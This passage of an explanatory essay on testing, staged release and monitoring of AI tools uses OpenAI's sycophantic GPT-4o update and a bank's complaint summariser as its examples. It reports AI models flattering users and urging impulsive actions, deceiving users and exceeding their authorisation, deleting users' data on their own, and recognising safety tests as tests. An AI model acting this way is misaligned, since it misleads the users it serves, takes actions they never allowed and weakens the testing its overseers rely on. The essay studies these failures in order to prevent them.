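Banks complain that they don't know what would satisfy an examiner. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to resolve many AI concerns themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, although there can't have been many in 2021. Flexible guidance also makes weak testing hard to challenge. One bank might check 300 summaries against the original letters while another checks 30 against a list of six criteria, and both could report that their tool had passed. FedScoop reports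 that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged US regulators to rescind policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers. If those limits stay, examiners will have fewer ways to press a bank to improve poor tests.

The argument against fixed lists of failures is strong, but a regulator could instead specify how firms search for failures. It could require a bank to check a random sample of summaries, of a stated size, against the original documents, let readers record faults that fit no category, and report how many planted errors the readers caught. Reading 300 summaries this way would take 50 hours, which is manageable for a large bank. None of these regimes has such a rule. It would suit summaries better than AI agents, whose mistakes may not show up in any document. A bank could also comply using readers who barely paid attention, unless the regulator set a minimum for how many planted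 errors they had to catch.

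## How do firms decide on release and catch what testing missed?

Firms decide on release by weighing test results, the opinions of people who have tried the system and, often, the results of a trial with a few users. These can conflict, as they did in one release that OpenAI has described in unusual detail.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was too quick to flatter users and agree with them, which is known as *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

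OpenAI had run offline evaluations of the update, using fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, general chat and personality. Experienced testers had also done "vibe checks" by talking to it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings, preferences and usage.

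The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the Model Spec, the company's published guidelines for its models, discourages sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

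The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of reply that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post of the same name, writes that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over testers' vibe checks. But the results didn't really conflict with the testers' judgment, because the offline evaluations didn't measure sycophancy and the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up that had helped train the model. A model trained to please users in the short term should do well on that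 measure whether or not it flatters them.

It is also unclear how vague the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the warning was this specific, someone could have turned it into a test within hours, for instance by asking the old and new versions to judge an obviously bad business plan. After the release, when a user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea "has potential".

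Restoring the earlier version only partly solved the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A bank that plans to fall back on an older version of its summariser therefore needs to know that version's faults too.

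### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI announced six changes to its process:

- Treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even without a precise measurement.
- Give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing.
- Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- In some cases, let interested users try a model before launch.
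- Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI later added the missing test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, so the model may partly have learned what the scoring method rewards. But early measurements in real conversations also showed sycophancy falling, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes further test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside researchers have also found improvements in later models, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

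Worse test results do not always block a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the previous version on mental health and emotional reliance, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm. In trials with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, so it released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

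As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring trial with users than to a warning from another source. This time, it had measured the behaviour in question during the trial, and the offline test used deliberately difficult conversations. The company also disclosed the poor results, as it had promised. It never promised to block every model that did worse on some test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted in July that OpenAI had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on releases or arranged independent verification of its fixes. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether these releases broke the promise.

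In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model because of its behaviour. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in OpenAI's tests the model deceived users more often than its predecessor and went beyond what they had authorised. OpenAI was acting on failures it had observed, so the case doesn't show that it would now block a launch because testers felt uneasy.

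### How often are hunches wrong?

The GPT-4o case makes testers' hunches look reliable because firms write long accounts of releases that go wrong, but nobody writes it up when a tester feels uneasy and the release goes well. A fair estimate of how reliable hunches are would require a record of every hunch and its outcome, which OpenAI has not published.

Medical researchers have kept such records. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners’ Gut Feelings* reports that patients who gave their doctor a sense of alarm were more than twice as likely as average to have cancer or another serious disease (18.4% versus 8.4%), though about four in five alarms were false. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* describes a study of children whose illness had not seemed severe when doctors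 examined them. Acting on gut feeling could have caught two of the six serious cases that doctors missed, but it would also have raised 44 false alarms.

Other results are less favourable. In *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, a sense of alarm alone did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection in feverish children. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covers 518 clinicians and 8,394 children with coughs and similar infections. Clinicians who felt something was wrong prescribed more antibiotics and made more referrals. But once the researchers adjusted for symptoms and other factors, the feeling was not associated with whether the child needed another consultation. Perhaps it mostly reflected signs the clinicians could have named, so it may help to ask an uneasy tester which outputs bothered her and why.

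Testers may do worse than doctors, who see thousands of patients and learn what happened to many of them. But following up a tester's worry is quicker than sending a child to hospital, because a colleague can reread the output.

Suppose the complaints summariser saves 15 minutes per file. With 160 files per working day, delaying its first release by two days to investigate a hunch loses 80 hours of staff time. If one hunch in five is right, the bank loses about 400 hours for each real problem it finds. At the rate in the study of missed cases, which was 23 alarms for each case caught, it loses 1,840 hours. Losing 400 hours seems reasonable for a problem that could harm 100 customers a year, but losing 1,840 might not. Delaying an update usually loses less time than delaying a first release, because staff can keep using the old version. OpenAI's release decision in April 2025 was about an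 update.

A firm can lose much more by blocking a release for longer. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to do complex work with less help, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness" on difficult tasks. OpenAI gave up that improvement, at least for a time, because the model also did things that users had not authorised.

Automatic tests raise false alarms too. When OpenAI investigated a GPT-5.5 score for hateful content, it found that the score reflected requests to translate such content, which its policies allow. A few wrong hunches are no more reason to ignore testers than this false alarm is to drop the test. A sensible rule for the bank is that a hunch leads to a short investigation but can't block a release by itself. The tester picks out the outputs that bothered her, a colleague compares the old and new versions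 on 50 files, and a named manager decides and records the reason.

### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a firm gives more people access to a system only after the system has met set conditions. OpenAI's A/B test was one such stage, but it had no measure that would have revealed the sycophancy. The bank should write down its conditions before it sees any results, so that a good average score can't later outweigh a serious failure.

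Suppose the bank has 20 complaint handlers who each close eight files a day. Its plan for the summariser might look like this:

| Stage | Conditions for starting | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run for four weeks | The tool passes the scenario suite, and the team has investigated every tester's objection | A fresh random sample of 300 summaries contains no serious failure, and the team has fixed the cause of any omission found by comparison with handlers' notes |
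| Four handlers for eight weeks | Each handler sees the letter beside the summary, and the bank can switch the tool off the same day | Handlers still open the letters, and they record vulnerabilities about as often as before |
| Ten handlers, then all 20 | Monitoring is running, and staff have practised working without the tool | No final exit: after a serious failure or a change of model, the bank returns to an earlier stage |

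During the silent run, the tool summarises live files, but handlers don't see the summaries and decide complaints from the letters as before. Afterwards, a reviewer looks for facts in the handler's notes that are missing from the summary. The notes serve as partial reference answers that nobody had to write specially. If a handler wrote "recently widowed, refund agreed", the reviewer can spot the omission without having thought of bereavement beforehand. In four weeks the tool would process 3,200 files. About 16 would mention a recent death, and the tool would omit it from about eight of those summaries. At three minutes per file, the comparison would take 160 hours. The reviewer would still miss any fact that the handler overlooked or didn't write down.

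Williams and colleagues did something similar by replaying past ChatGPT conversations. In *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI says it has used this method to find gaps in its evaluations and inform release decisions. Because the inputs come from real use, a model is also less likely to identify them as a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, one model identified standard safety tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time. Unlike the replay, a silent run at the bank includes the current scanner, the current document search and this month's complaints.

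Neither exercise shows what people do with the summaries, which requires a trial with a small group of users. The bank may discover that handlers stop opening the letters after two weeks, or that they paste the summaries into replies to customers, a use nobody had tested. The hospital pilot of AI-drafted clinic notes was a small trial of this kind.

The bank can also compare how often handlers with and without the tool record a vulnerability. Suppose the rate is 6% of complaints without the tool and 4% among the four handlers who use it. After eight weeks, when the four have handled 1,280 files, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The four might have different habits, so the bank should also check their earlier rates. This comparison could reveal that disclosures are going missing before anyone knows which kind. But if the tool drops only bereavements, the four would record about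 three deaths instead of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-5.1. Its measurements had wide error bars because the failures were very rare and the A/B tests were small.

Wider use exposes the tool to rare letters and changing circumstances, but it also makes the tool harder to withdraw. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and finally retired it in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. The bank's handlers are unlikely to become attached to a summariser in that way, but the bank may come to depend on the time it saves. At 15 minutes per file, switching it off would add 40 hours of work a day, enough for about five more handlers.

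### Monitoring without reference answers

Once the summariser is in use, the bank still has no answer key, so it has to combine several imperfect signals.

Experts can read a random sample of summaries against the original files. Reading forty a week would take just under seven hours. A failure that affects one summary in 400 would then turn up about once every ten weeks, if the readers recognise it. There is a 37% chance that a ten-week sample contains none. The random sample is the only one of these signals that doesn't depend on somebody having noticed a problem or on a change in the system, but it is slow to find rare failures.

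Staff edits cost nothing extra to collect. Additions are the most useful, because they show what the tool left out. If several handlers add a death to a summary, the tool is probably prone to omitting bereavements. But if handlers open the letter for only one file in five, they will correct at most about 20 of the 100 summaries a year that omit a bereavement, and the rest will look fine in the log. A fall in edits may also mean that handlers have stopped checking, so the bank should record how often they open the letter. Overrides, where a handler rejects something the tool suggested, have the same weakness.

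Complaints can reveal harm that staff never saw, but people don't always complain about a failure. In March 2025, before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people were delighted, so a team that read only complaints would have missed them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Monitoring can have the same gaps as the test plan. At the bank, someone should read second letters and ombudsman referrals without a list of expected faults, although these leave out the many customers who give up after the first reply.

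Software can track shifts in inputs and outputs, such as the share of scanned letters, the length of summaries or how often they mention a vulnerability. If 5% of summaries mention one in January and 3% do in March, somebody should find out why. Customers may have changed, or a new prompt may be causing the tool to omit disclosures. But a fault present from the first day causes no shift, so this tracking won't reveal that a tool has always omitted half of the bereavements.

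A supplier can also change the model. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April update to ChatGPT because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Instant warns that the company keeps revising its models, so scores for older ones may differ from those first published. The model may be more stable for firms that build on it through the supplier's programming interface. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left developers' access unchanged at the time. The bank should use a fixed version where it can and rerun its scenario suite weekly in case something changes without notice.

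When the bank knows a change is coming, it can also run the old and new versions on the same 200 real files and read the pairs of outputs whose facts differ. This can reveal failures that no scenario covers, but not an omission that both versions make.

### From a first report to a new test

Suppose the bereavement omission gets through all of these checks, and a handler discovers it six months after release when she happens to open the widow's letter. The team first reopens the customer's complaint and corrects the decision if necessary. It also saves the trace, the prompt and the model version before anyone changes them, and tells handlers to read every letter until further notice.

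Next, the team looks for the cause. The trace shows that the sentence about her husband reached the model, so the scanner didn't cause the omission. The team runs the file 20 times, and the summary omits the death in 11 of those runs. When the team moves the sentence to the opening paragraph, no run omits the death. When they move it back and remove the prompt's instruction to "concentrate on the disputed charge", only two runs omit it. The instruction is apparently the main cause, and it matters most when the death comes in the middle of a letter.

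The cause of a failure can easily lie outside the model. The Vietnamese bank in Luong and Sanyal's June paper missed sanctions matches because of a rule about accents, and replacing a language model would not have fixed that.

The team then searches for other customers affected by the same failure. In six months the tool has summarised 20,000 files. About 100 mention a recent death, and about 50 of those summaries leave it out. A search for "died", "funeral" and "widow" might find 80 of those 100 files, including about 40 with the omission. A language model could search the rest for indirect wording such as "since I lost John". The team can't easily show that it has found everyone. If 20 files that mention a death remain among about 19,700 others, a random sample of 500 has a 60% chance of containing none of them. The team should also look for omitted illnesses and job losses, since the same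 instruction may have led the model to drop those.

For the fix, the team replaces the instruction with one to report anything the customer discloses about health, family or money that could affect how the bank should treat her. A narrower instruction would risk overfitting to the widow's letter. The team then adds the following to its records:

- **Scenario tests.** The widow's letter, the same letter without the death, and versions with a dead mother, a euphemism and a cancer diagnosis. The team hides some of these from the developers.
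- **Hazard entry.** "The bank decides a complaint without knowing about a disclosed vulnerability. Cause: an instruction to focus on the dispute leads the tool to drop personal circumstances."
- **Monitoring.** A monthly sample of letters that disclose a vulnerability, because the general sample found too few of them.

Before release, the team reruns the whole suite, since longer summaries might now bury the refund, and has readers check a fresh random sample.

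OpenAI also built a test after an incident, though it took three months to publish results from its sycophancy evaluation and longer to cover related problems. By March 2026 its tests included simulated conversations that adapt to the model's replies, because some failures emerge only over many exchanges.

Opposing lawyers check what law firms file, which gives the firms a source of error reports that banks lack. In May 2025 Latham & Watkins was defending Anthropic in a copyright case when the other side questioned whether an article cited in an expert's statement existed. The firm said in a court filing that the article was real, but that a lawyer had used Claude to format the citation, Claude had given the wrong title and authors, and the firm's manual check had missed the error. It said it had added further levels of review. Most of the bank's customers have nobody to check for such errors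 on their behalf, so the bank has to look for them itself.

### Limiting use instead of testing more

More testing helps a firm find failures before they cause harm. A firm can also limit what a system can do, which reduces the harm even from failures nobody anticipated.

Limits are most effective when a system takes actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* covers two reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had irreversibly deleted users' data on its own. An OpenAI employee wrote that he had "never seen anything like this occur." Read-only access would have prevented the deletions, and sending deleted files to a recoverable folder would have let users restore them. Neither precaution requires predicting why the model would delete something.

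The complaints summariser should have read-only access too, so that it can't close a complaint or write to a customer. But this wouldn't have helped the widow, because the harm came from what the handler didn't know. The bank could do more by using the tool only for statements, call logs and earlier correspondence, and requiring handlers to read the customer's own letter. They would then learn of the husband's death even if nobody had listed bereavement as a risk.

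If a letter takes three minutes to read, this rule adds 2,000 hours of work a year. Checking 3,000 summaries against their files takes only 500 hours and, if all are clean, would support an upper limit of 40 serious failures a year. But that test only estimates how many failures remain, while reading the letters prevents some of them. If the summariser saves 15 minutes on each of 40,000 files, or 10,000 hours, the bank would have time for both. The rule won't help if handlers skim the letters, and it doesn't cover a death mentioned only in a phone call.

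The bank could also make its decisions reversible. Before rejecting a complaint, it could send the customer a list of the facts it relied on and ask whether anything important is missing. The widow would notice the omission because she knows what she wrote. But some customers won't reply, and others will find it painful to repeat what they have already explained. Paying a refund late also wouldn't undo the distress caused by a standard reply that ignored a death.

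People also tend to relax the limits on a tool as they come to trust it. Handlers may start pasting summaries into letters, or managers may extend the tool to mortgage complaints because it worked well on overdrafts. Each new use brings inputs and harms that the earlier tests didn't cover, so the bank should treat it as a new release and begin again with a silent run.
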